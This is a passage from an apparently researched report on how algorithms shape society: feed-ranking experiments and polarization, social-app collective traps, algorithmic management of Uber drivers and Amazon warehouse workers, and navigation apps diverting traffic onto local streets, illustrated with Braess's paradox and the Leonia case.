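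Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with the academics on these studies but could not veto the findings. Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the project, called the research rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

Researchers working without the platform's help found more on X, then called Twitter. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets. The researchers measured the differences between the two sets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings normally vary. By convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect.

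The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Readers were reacting to single tweets, and their feelings might not have lasted until the next day.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such feelings last after people stop scrolling. For the study, published in *Science* in 2025, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension before the 2024 US election. A language model identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as support for partisan violence or hatred of the other party. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

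Afterwards, people who had seen fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a comparison group did. People who had seen more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American hostility between parties. Each true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

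A longer experiment found a similar effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. One ranking promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable outlets. On average, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer. The broader polarization index that the researchers had chosen in advance changed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that also changed its phone app might have a larger effect.

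### Why switching off an algorithm may change nothing

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens both when people start using an algorithmic feed and when they stop. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. Neither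 switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

The algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists, and fewer by news organisations. Some users began to follow conservative activists as a result. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so these users would still see the activists' posts if they switched to one.

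Suppose the algorithm introduces two similar men to the same activist in 2018, and both follow him. In 2020 an experiment gives one of them a chronological feed. Both men still see the activist's posts, so their opinions stay alike. The experiment correctly shows that removing the algorithm has no effect, even if the algorithm changed both men's opinions two years earlier.

This could explain the null results on Facebook, but the finding about switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed when the algorithmic feed was the default. They may respond differently from people who never change the setting.

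The experiments also differed in what they changed. A chronological feed on Facebook removes some insults but adds untrustworthy content, so its effects might cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts. Tech Policy Press argues that a chronological feed is a poor alternative, partly because posts from all the groups and pages a person has joined need ranking to fit together well.

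The effect of a chronological feed on engagement may also depend on timing. In a simulation described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), switching to one increased engagement in about a third of the months but not in the others.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. If an algorithm promotes hostile posts, politicians and creators may write more of them, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues point out that comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds would miss this effect, which could be larger than anything researchers have measured.

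### Have feeds radicalised politics and shifted elections?

*Memetic Capture* treats it as established that recommendation algorithms can do both. The experiments support a much weaker claim. Changing what a feed promotes can make people slightly more or less hostile to the other party, and in 2023 X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right, mainly those of Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed. Philine Widmer, who worked on the X study, told PsyPost that the effects were small by the usual standards but appeared after only seven weeks, while many people have used such feeds for years.

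X also doesn't seem to fit the description of a filter bubble, in which each side would see more of its own content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's algorithm showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content than their chronological feeds did, and showed right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, so the slant isn't purely the work of X's current owner, Elon Musk.

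The closest thing to evidence about elections is a study in which some Facebook and Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 vote. They reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The difference also reflects the loss of the whole platform, including friends' posts and adverts, so the study can't isolate the effect of ranking.

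Feeds could still have effects that matter but are too small for experiments to detect. If a fifth of voters use a platform and its feed moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other, 0.2% of all votes switch. That changes the winning margin by 0.4 percentage points, which could decide a very close race. In an experiment with two groups of 2,500 people, chance alone would often produce a difference of one point. Averages can also hide a handful of people whom a feed has radicalised. These possibilities are reasons for more research, but they don't show that feeds have already had such effects.

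### Users who would rather the app did not exist

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that people who choose to keep their accounts are better off with them. The study involved more than 1,000 American college students.

Researchers asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked about a plan for all participating students at the same university to deactivate their accounts together. The students had reason to answer honestly, because their choices could determine real payments and deactivations.

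| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if the other participants were quitting | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |

One study estimated that about 60% of TikTok's active users and 46% of Instagram's would have been better off if nobody had the app. Suppose a student is $10 worse off when she and her friends all use TikTok than when none of them do. If she alone quits, she misses the jokes and invitations, and is $50 worse off than if nobody used it. She would therefore need to be paid $40 to quit alone, but would pay $10 for nobody to have the app. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

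The students might simply dislike technology companies, so Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the exercise with map apps, which people did want to exist. One weakness of the study is that the mass deactivation would happen only if enough students signed up, and participants put the chance of that at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely had an even stronger preference for being without the app, so doubts about the plan probably didn't create the result.

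The trap has the same structure as the speed race between trading firms, but it involves friends instead of competitors. Each student is free to leave, but a student who leaves while their friends stay is worse off. Time spent on TikTok is therefore weak evidence of whether a student is glad that it exists.

### Addictive design in court

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who say that social media harmed them have sued over design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had started using their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, most of it from Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta argued that her problems came from her life outside the app, and YouTube argued that it is more like television than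 a social network. Both companies said they would appeal.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. That case was more about sexual exploitation than ranking.

The feed experiments offer the plaintiffs little support. Gauthier et al. and Stray et al. both looked for effects on well-being and found none. But both studied adults, changed their feeds for weeks or months, and left endless scrolling in place.

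Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a user's personal data. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let people keep their chosen feed, because its apps kept returning them to the profiled one. Users who switch may also go on seeing the accounts that the old feed led them to follow, if the experiment on X is a guide.

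In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the EU's Digital Services Act. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised feed, and suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the finding. If its final decision goes against a platform, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

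### What people say they want

Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they had just read. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the newest tweets. For political tweets, they preferred the newest by 0.18 standard deviations, although Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

Ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted produced a less angry feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and insults aimed at the reader's own side. Insults aimed at the other side were about as common as before. A feed built on people's stated wishes might be more pleasant to read but also more one-sided.

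Platforms that sell advertising have a reason to prefer whatever keeps people watching, but making feeds less hostile may reduce use only slightly. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X, liked posts or shared them. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 19 seconds more on X. Participants also reported slightly fewer good experiences, so users did not simply prefer less hostility.

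YouTube has tried to measure satisfaction since it found that watch time wasn't enough. It asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". But a viewer may give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so the company hired people to assess videos, trained software to copy their judgments, and in 2019 began to demote what it calls borderline content. In the US, watch time from recommendations of such videos fell by 70% among people who didn't subscribe to the channels.

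Christiano expected corrections to accumulate like this, but these don't seem to have hurt YouTube much. When the company demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

YouTube now says one of its algorithm's two goals is long-term viewer satisfaction. Most viewers don't fill in its satisfaction surveys, so a machine learning model predicts how they would have answered.

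## Algorithms as managers of drivers, couriers and warehouse workers, 2012 to 2026

Leaving a ride-hailing app is harder than leaving a recommender feed, because a driver who closes the app loses the day's pay rather than just some entertainment. When Uber opened in London in 2012, its software did the work of a taxi dispatcher, and it later took on much of a supervisor's job. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers.

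*Algorithms at Work* (2020), by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, classifies six ways employers use algorithms to manage workers. Two are for directing workers, two for evaluating them and two for disciplining them.

| Purpose | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restrict what workers know or can do | Uber's app hides what the passenger paid |
| Direct | Recommend an action | Amazon's software suggests moving staff to a busier area |
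| Evaluate | Record what workers do | A workstation counts the seconds between scans |
| Evaluate | Rate them | Passengers give drivers stars |
| Discipline | Replace them | A platform deactivates a driver's account |
| Discipline | Reward them | A driver gets a bonus for reaching a set number of trips |

Foremen did most of these things long before computers. Software makes it cheap to do them to every worker, all day.

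### One ride from request to payment

Suppose a woman in London orders a ride across the city.

1. The app quotes a price. When requests outnumber free cars, the software raises it, so that some passengers wait and more drivers come to the area. This is surge pricing. She can refuse the price but can't negotiate it.
2. The software picks a driver, usually one nearby. No dispatcher checks the choice.
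3. The driver's phone shows an offer, which expires within seconds. Declining it is the driver's only way to overrule the software.
4. After the trip, Uber charges her and pays the driver under rules that its managers set in advance.
5. She gives the driver between one and five stars, which count towards the driver's average.
6. If the average falls too low, or the software detects possible fraud, the platform may deactivate the driver. Only its staff can restore the account.

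Drivers are wary of declining too many jobs. One driver quoted in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) described turning down two, hearing nothing for a while and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?"

That suspicion is reasonable for American platforms. Human Rights Watch (2025) examined seven companies for *The Gig Trap* and found that six used algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay. Besides its survey in Texas, it interviewed 95 platform workers across the US between 2021 and 2023. According to its account in Common Dreams (2025), the number and pay of the jobs a worker gets often depend on customer ratings, acceptance rates and punctuality. Interviews can show that workers feel pressure to accept bad jobs, but not how much they lose by refusing.

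Online freelance marketplaces can have a similar effect through their search rankings. A designer whose score falls appears lower in clients' results and may lose work without anyone dismissing her.

Couriers work under the same kind of software, though its strictness varies by platform. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which couriers for the delivery company Wolt found its software less harsh than Uber's. Couriers often have little protection if they get hurt. Graeme Franes, who delivered food by bicycle in Scotland, told Human Rights Watch (2026) that he couldn't work for six months after an attack broke his arm, and had to rely on friends and family. Companies in many countries avoid paying for social security by classifying such workers as independent contractors.

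### Drivers' pay without a fixed formula

An Uber fare in Britain used to depend on distance and time. Uber took a fixed 20% of it, later 25%, so drivers earned more whenever passengers paid more. If a surge raised a £10 fare to £18, a driver on the 25% rate received £13.50 instead of £7.50.

Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. Software now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the time, the place, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber has banned them from asking.

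Binns and colleagues found a way around this. With the help of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, 258 drivers used data protection law to get their own records from Uber. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They show how pay changed, after inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance:

| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
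|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only trips and driving to pick-ups | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Counting time spent waiting for jobs as well | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Uber prefers the first definition of working time, and a British employment tribunal preferred the second. The difference between the rows suggests that most of the loss came from longer waits. Dividing one row by the other shows that drivers earned money during about 60% of their time on the app before the change and 53% after it. An influx of new drivers could have lengthened waits even under the old formula, and drivers told the researchers that there had been one. Uber pays nothing for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it very little.

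Binns and colleagues accept that their study can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. Their volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. Still, of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the pricing change and 21 earned more.

*Gig Companies Are Using Your Data to See How Low a Wage* (Sheera, 2026) reports Worker Info Exchange's estimate that British drivers lost a total of £1.2 billion in the year to March 2025. That looks high, because it comes to £12,000 each when spread over Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The fall of £3.14 an hour in the table would cost someone who drives 40 hours a week for 48 weeks about £6,000, and many drivers work less than that.

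Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a time. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips, then used more than 60 facts about each trip to predict pay in the next year. A model trained on 2021 explained about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. One trained on 2022 did far worse in 2023 than guessing the average, but one trained on 2023 explained 89% of the variation in 2024. The researchers needed thousands of trips pooled from many drivers to find the pattern in the new pay, while a driver has only their own trips to learn from.

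Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that dynamic pay keeps testing how little workers will accept. The records don't show whether this is true. Drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more of their offers than drivers whose pay fell. One would expect the opposite if the software mainly underpaid those who accept any offer.

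Individual bonuses are easier to observe. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes a driver, Domingo, who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. In some weeks Uber offered bonuses to his friends but not to him.

### One warehouse shift

Amazon's warehouse workers are mostly employees with human managers, so in principle a manager can overrule the software. Cheon and Erickson (2025) point out in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* that researchers know much less about such workers than about gig workers. The fullest public account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a critical report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, who interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon.

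A stower takes goods from a bin, scans them and puts them on robotic shelving. At one warehouse the target was 250 items an hour, with about 12 seconds between scans. A timer on the workstation restarts at each scan. The screen may also offer games in which faster workers advance faster. According to an internal audit tool, the games raised productivity by 20%, though Amazon says they are voluntary and not meant to speed people up.

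If a warehouse worker stops scanning, the software starts counting "unknown idle time". In December 2023 it recorded 48 minutes of this for one worker, who explained that he had needed the toilet several times. The software measured the time, but his manager decided how much of it to excuse. The manager allowed 14 minutes, including the walk there and back across a very large building, and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

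Each week, Amazon also compares workers who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. Repeated warnings can lead to dismissal, although Amazon says this is rare. Among 200 stowers, the slowest 5% is always ten people, however fast everyone works. In 2020 the system flagged people in this group only if they also worked at or below half the expected rate, so it might often have flagged nobody. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applies.

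Managers don't always make the system more lenient. Reuters' *Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices at single U.S. warehouse* reports that in 2021 Amazon began averaging idle time over longer periods and acknowledged that some managers had wrongly punished workers instead of coaching them. When Amazon paused discipline for slow work early in the pandemic, managers wrote more people up for behaviour, attendance and safety instead.

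### Speed and injuries

In March 2020 Amazon stopped monitoring work rates and disciplining slow workers, and let people take unlimited unpaid time off. Injury rates fell to 40% below their 2019 level. To find out why, an internal team called Project Soteria examined 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees, and concluded that the pause in discipline had helped. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness.

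The team asked Amazon to keep the pause while it continued its research. Senior leaders refused, saying they worried about "negatively impacting rate/productivity" and late deliveries. In October 2020 Amazon brought discipline back for the slowest 3% instead of 5%, and later returned to 5%.

Amazon calls the Soteria analysis flawed and says its own economists rejected it. Doubt is reasonable because the pandemic changed many things at once, and because a worker whose back already hurts may slow down, get a warning and then report the injury. Amazon also points to a Washington State judge who ruled that regulators had not shown that its pace of work was hazardous.

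Amazon's main defence is weaker. The company says that its rate of recordable injuries in the US fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster, so speed can't be causing injuries. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers, not to pushing workers harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast people work in its warehouses, and the trend can't show whether a faster pace injures them. The committee found that Amazon's warehouses still recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare its warehouses with those of other large employers, which makes its record look better.

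### When workers were scarce

Amazon enforced its warning system much less strictly when it ran short of staff. According to Fortune (2022), a person who worked there until early 2022 said "it was almost impossible to get fired" and recalled managers joking that it didn't matter what they wrote workers up for, because human resources would excuse it.

Kulveit and colleagues' idea of implicit influence fits this episode well. Amazon could not easily replace the workers, so they did not need to vote or strike for the rules to matter less. The evidence is one person's recollection, but it makes sense that a company struggling to hire would dismiss fewer people.

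Robots could weaken that kind of influence. *Fortune* (2025) describes a *New York Times* investigation into internal plans to eventually automate about 75% of Amazon's operations, which might let the company avoid hiring for about 600,000 future jobs. Amazon responded that the documents reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy, according to *Chain Store Age*. *Fortune* also quotes a prediction that a highly automated warehouse could still employ a thousand people or more, because cheaper operations would bring more orders, and robots need repairs and make mistakes. Amazon could avoid that hiring and still employ many people in its warehouses. Even without layoffs, workers lose leverage if the company no longer struggles to fill jobs.

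### Who overrules the software?

Workers who depart from software's instructions sometimes improve on them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose software told them which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. In some cases they had information that the software lacked and found a better solution. In others the instructions were too awkward to follow exactly, or the packer preferred not to follow them. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

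Rather than trying to make packers obey, the researchers trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a bigger box, and changed the instructions for those packages beforehand. In a randomised trial, the share of targeted packages switched to bigger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. The packers influenced the software only as a source of data, without anyone having to ask them what was wrong with the boxes.

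In spring 2019 Amazon told managers at one warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, software that recommended where to put staff and updated its advice every 15 minutes. They could override it if something went wrong, but the company mostly told them "to sit on their hands", according to BloombergQuint. One manager believed his team would have done better without the software.

By 2026 Amazon was testing a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes. Internal documents projected that it would save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year, but Amazon disputes those figures, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Managers again resisted. Many thought a warehouse changes too quickly for the software to follow, and they found loopholes to keep more staff in their areas, according to BGR's *Amazon's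 AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

The company's planners saw these overrides as the problem. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, describes a planning document that made enforcement the final goal for 2026. In another document, planners argued that Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy unless people followed it. This is a fair point about testing, but it also gives the company a reason to remove managers' discretion before it knows whether the software's advice is better than their judgment. Amazon says that the documents are early and unrepresentative, that the test covers a few warehouses, and that managers still make the final decisions.

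### The spread to ordinary workplaces

Most employers are far less strict than this, but many use some of the same tools. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) report on an OECD survey of 6,047 mid-level managers. In 2024, 90% of the American managers worked at firms with at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%.

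These numbers include software that merely records working hours or draws up a rota, so they are less dramatic than they sound. Tools that punish poor performance were much less common, at 14% across all six countries. American firms combine unusually many tools. The OECD found that 76% of American managers worked at firms with ten or more of the 15 types it asked about, while European firms typically had three to five.

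About 60% of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, and many said they gained autonomy, unlike the managers at Amazon. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, most commonly (28%) that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (OECD). The same lack of clear accountability let SafeRent and the landlords who used it each treat a rejected tenant as the other's responsibility.

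The managers reported that almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives about the tools, but workers may see it differently. In a Finnish survey for the think tank FEPS, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication about algorithms or felt able to influence how it used them. CEC European Managers, which represents managers' associations, describes EU data in which 70% of younger platform workers reported facing leaderboards, compared with about 49% of those aged 50 to 65.

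### What workers and customers get in return

Flexible hours are a benefit of platform work. A driver can work while the children are at school, stop when tired and start again the next day without asking anyone. This freedom is less useful when drivers can't tell which hours will pay well, but it still helps the many people who would find it hard to combine an ordinary job with caring for a relative.

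Passengers benefit because an app can find a nearby car in seconds, whereas they once had to phone a dispatcher or wait in the street for a taxi. Drivers benefit too if they spend less time looking for customers. But some of the speed comes from having many drivers wait nearby without pay, as drivers pointed out to Binns and colleagues.

Software may also reduce favouritism, since a human supervisor can save the easy jobs for friends. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bing Bai and colleagues tested how workers react to algorithmic task assignment in a 15-day experiment with people who collected goods in an Alibaba warehouse. Productivity rose by an average of 17.9% when workers believed that an algorithm had assigned their tasks, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This shows that people may work harder when they trust the process,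 but not that the process is fair. Earlier research cited by Binns and colleagues found that workers considered algorithmic decisions less fair than those of human managers. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no effect or an increase.

### How much of the fare Uber keeps

Before dynamic pricing, Uber took 25% of a British fare. Binns and colleagues found that its median share afterwards was 29%. At that rate, the driver gets £14.20 of a £20 fare instead of £15.

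Uber says its share has been stable, and the mean was indeed still 25%. The mean and the median can differ because Uber loses money on some trips and takes more than half of the fare on others. It also tends to take a larger share of expensive fares. Five invented trips show how this works:

| Passenger pays | Uber's share | Uber keeps | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | −10% | −£0.60 | £6.60 |
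| £10 | 25% | £2.50 | £7.50 |
| £12 | 29% | £3.48 | £8.52 |
| £20 | 35% | £7.00 | £13.00 |
| £32 | 46% | £14.72 | £17.28 |

The mean of the five shares is 25% and the median is 29%. But Uber keeps £27.10 of the £80 that passengers paid, or about 34%, when it would have kept £20 under the old rule. A company can therefore truthfully report an unchanged average share while it takes more of the money.

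Binns and colleagues also estimated how much Uber kept from each hour of driving after paying the driver but before its other costs. This rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Dynamic pricing probably didn't cause all of the rise, because the earlier period includes the pandemic and a year in which Uber took only 20% of fares. If drivers' hours and fares were spread evenly over that period, the move to 25% would by itself account for a rise of about 10%. Passengers also paid more in the later period, so Uber would have made more money even if its share hadn't changed.

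Since December 2024, Uber has shown drivers the average share of fares it kept each week, calculated after subtracting passenger discounts and some fees. Drivers still can't see whether it kept a tenth or half of a particular fare.

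## Navigation apps and local streets, 2013 to 2026

In June 2013 Google paid about $1 billion for Waze, an Israeli navigation app that worked out traffic speeds from its users' phones. Most drivers can ignore Waze without penalty, though couriers cannot if their employers choose the route. Drivers who have a choice follow it because it usually saves them time. The complaints came from residents of side streets, whether or not they used the app.

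By late 2014, residents of Sherman Oaks in Los Angeles were complaining about queues of commuters on their narrow streets, beside one of America's busiest motorways. Some tried to fool Waze by reporting crashes that hadn't happened. This rarely worked for long, because other drivers' phones showed that traffic was moving normally. New Jersey had similar trouble near the I-95 and I-80 motorways, where some residents said they couldn't get out of their driveways in the morning, according to SSTI's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* (2018).

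### How the fastest route can slow everyone down

A navigation app divides the road network into short stretches, estimates how long each currently takes to drive, and searches for the route with the shortest total time. If a stretch of motorway that normally takes 6 minutes now takes 20, a 12-minute route past a school becomes the fastest.

Navigation apps choose routes to minimize the user's own travel time, without counting the delay to other drivers or the noise for people who live along the route. Researchers call this selfish routing, because each driver takes their own quickest route.

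In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that when drivers each choose their own fastest route, adding a road can lengthen everyone's trip. Suppose 4,000 people drive from a suburb to a city each morning and can take either of two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road that takes (cars ÷ 100) minutes and continues on a wide road that always takes 45. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in reverse order. Drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

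Now the city opens a free shortcut that joins the two narrow roads and takes no time to cross.

1. The first driver to try it spends 20 minutes on each narrow road and arrives in 40 minutes, which saves 25.
2. Other drivers follow, and both narrow roads slow down.
3. When all 4,000 use the shortcut, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80.
4. A driver who goes back to either old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does.

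Everyone now loses 15 minutes a day, although every driver has made the best choice available. The first driver to switch saved 25 minutes and delayed 2,000 other people by 0.6 seconds each, or 20 minutes in all, so the group came out ahead. After about 500 drivers have switched, each further switch still saves that driver time but delays the others by more in total.

The effect also depends on how many people are on the road:

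| Cars | Trip without the shortcut | Trip with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4,000 | 65 minutes | 80 minutes |

When an app shows thousands of commuters a shortcut that only locals used to know, it can have much the same effect as building a new one.

A planner who controlled all 4,000 cars would send 500 of them through the shortcut. Those drivers would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an average of slightly under 65. But an app that tried this would have to give most of its users a route 22.5 minutes slower than the one it gave the rest. Many of those users would presumably switch to an app that didn't. The trading firms in the speed race had the same problem, since any firm that held back alone would lose out to the others.

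### Models and measurements of real traffic

Apps can have this effect even if most drivers don't use them. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes a model in which app users leave a crowded motorway for local main roads until both take equally long. In the paper's example, this happens when only about 17% of drivers use an app. No driver can then save time by switching roads, but traffic as a whole moves inefficiently because the local roads have stop signs and traffic lights and weren't designed for so many cars. Théophile Cabannes and colleagues modelled app routing as a game between drivers and found that traffic across Los Angeles would get steadily closer to this selfish outcome as more people used apps.

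If an app uses live traffic information to tell everyone that a road is clear, they may all arrive there together and jam it. *Routing Games over Time with FIFO policy* (2017) proves that, in the worst case, drivers who keep recalculating the fastest route from current traffic could go round in circles forever. Real apps also forecast traffic, which should make such loops very unlikely.

Other studies have found benefits. In 2021 Google researchers simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that navigation cut its users' travel time by 6.5% and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. The traffic data dates from the pandemic, when roads were emptier than usual, and the estimate covers people who used the app, not people who lived along the new routes.

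*Routing Around the Queue* (Maglaras, Boustras and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system that sends drivers along the route with the lowest combined time and emissions. Cars could take a short road with traffic lights or a longer bypass without any. The system made little difference in light traffic, but it moderately reduced total emissions when a queue was growing at the lights. Extra traffic made the shortcut in Braess's example harmful, but it made this diversion more useful, probably because the bypass had spare capacity, which residential streets usually lack.

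Software could also coordinate drivers instead of sending each one along the quickest route. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) describes a system that relieved the worst congestion in a simulation of New York City. The paper compares the system with a standard shortest-path method, so the results don't show how much it would improve on today's apps.

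Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) points out that most research on low-emission routing has used idealised or fairly small road networks rather than real cities with real travel patterns. Measurements on side streets are harder to find, and some from the best-known dispute over apps didn't support the residents.

### Leonia closes its streets

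Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York, and drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades before navigation apps. According to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief blamed apps for bringing in thousands more cars a day, which he felt his 18 officers couldn't handle.

Leonia's residents had no influence over Waze as customers, because Waze would have lost almost nothing if they had all deleted the app. But they could elect a council, and in January 2018 the town closed 60 streets during rush hour to anyone who didn't live or have business in town, with a $200 fine for violators.

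By May the borough hadn't fined anyone (BTPM, 2018), but traffic had become calmer (Planetizen, 2018). One likely reason is that the apps now showed the streets as off-limits to outsiders, as CBS News found. The mayor had been working with Waze and Google Maps for some time, but the routes changed because the law changed.

Shop owners also complained that the ban lost them customers, and residents found it awkward to invite friends from out of town. Jacqueline Rosa, who drove through Leonia every day on her way home to Edgewater, told News 12 New Jersey that without the side streets she had to sit in the New York traffic. She sued, and the state's transport department joined the case.

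In August 2018 the court struck down Leonia's street closures in *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* because they affected a state road and the borough had not asked the state to approve them (Bariso, 2018). The judge also ordered the borough to remove its signs and tell the apps that the streets were open again.

Leonia passed new versions of the rules that September, but the state rejected them in 2020. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The state had counted traffic and concluded that Leonia's rush-hour problems did not come from drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge. It also expected the closures to create new hazards.

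Leonia argued that three years of traffic counts supported its rules. The court's ruling suggests that residents can blame an app for traffic that has other causes, especially in a town that was a shortcut long before Waze existed. It doesn't prove that the apps were harmless, because the court only had to decide whether the state had acted reasonably.

Some cities instead adopted traffic rules that applied to all drivers. Baxter Street is one of the steepest in Los Angeles, and residents complained about crashes involving drivers who had followed apps there. In 2018 the city made part of the street one-way. Fremont, California, banned some rush-hour turns into residential areas. Apps generally include one-way streets and turn bans in their maps, so these rules can divert traffic without police having to check where each driver lives.

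### Is losing a sense of direction losing power?

Drivers who know an area can tell when an app has chosen a bad road, but people who always follow directions may never learn the area. In a 2008 Japanese experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, people who walked with a GPS device took longer routes than people who had been shown the way, and drew less accurate maps afterwards.

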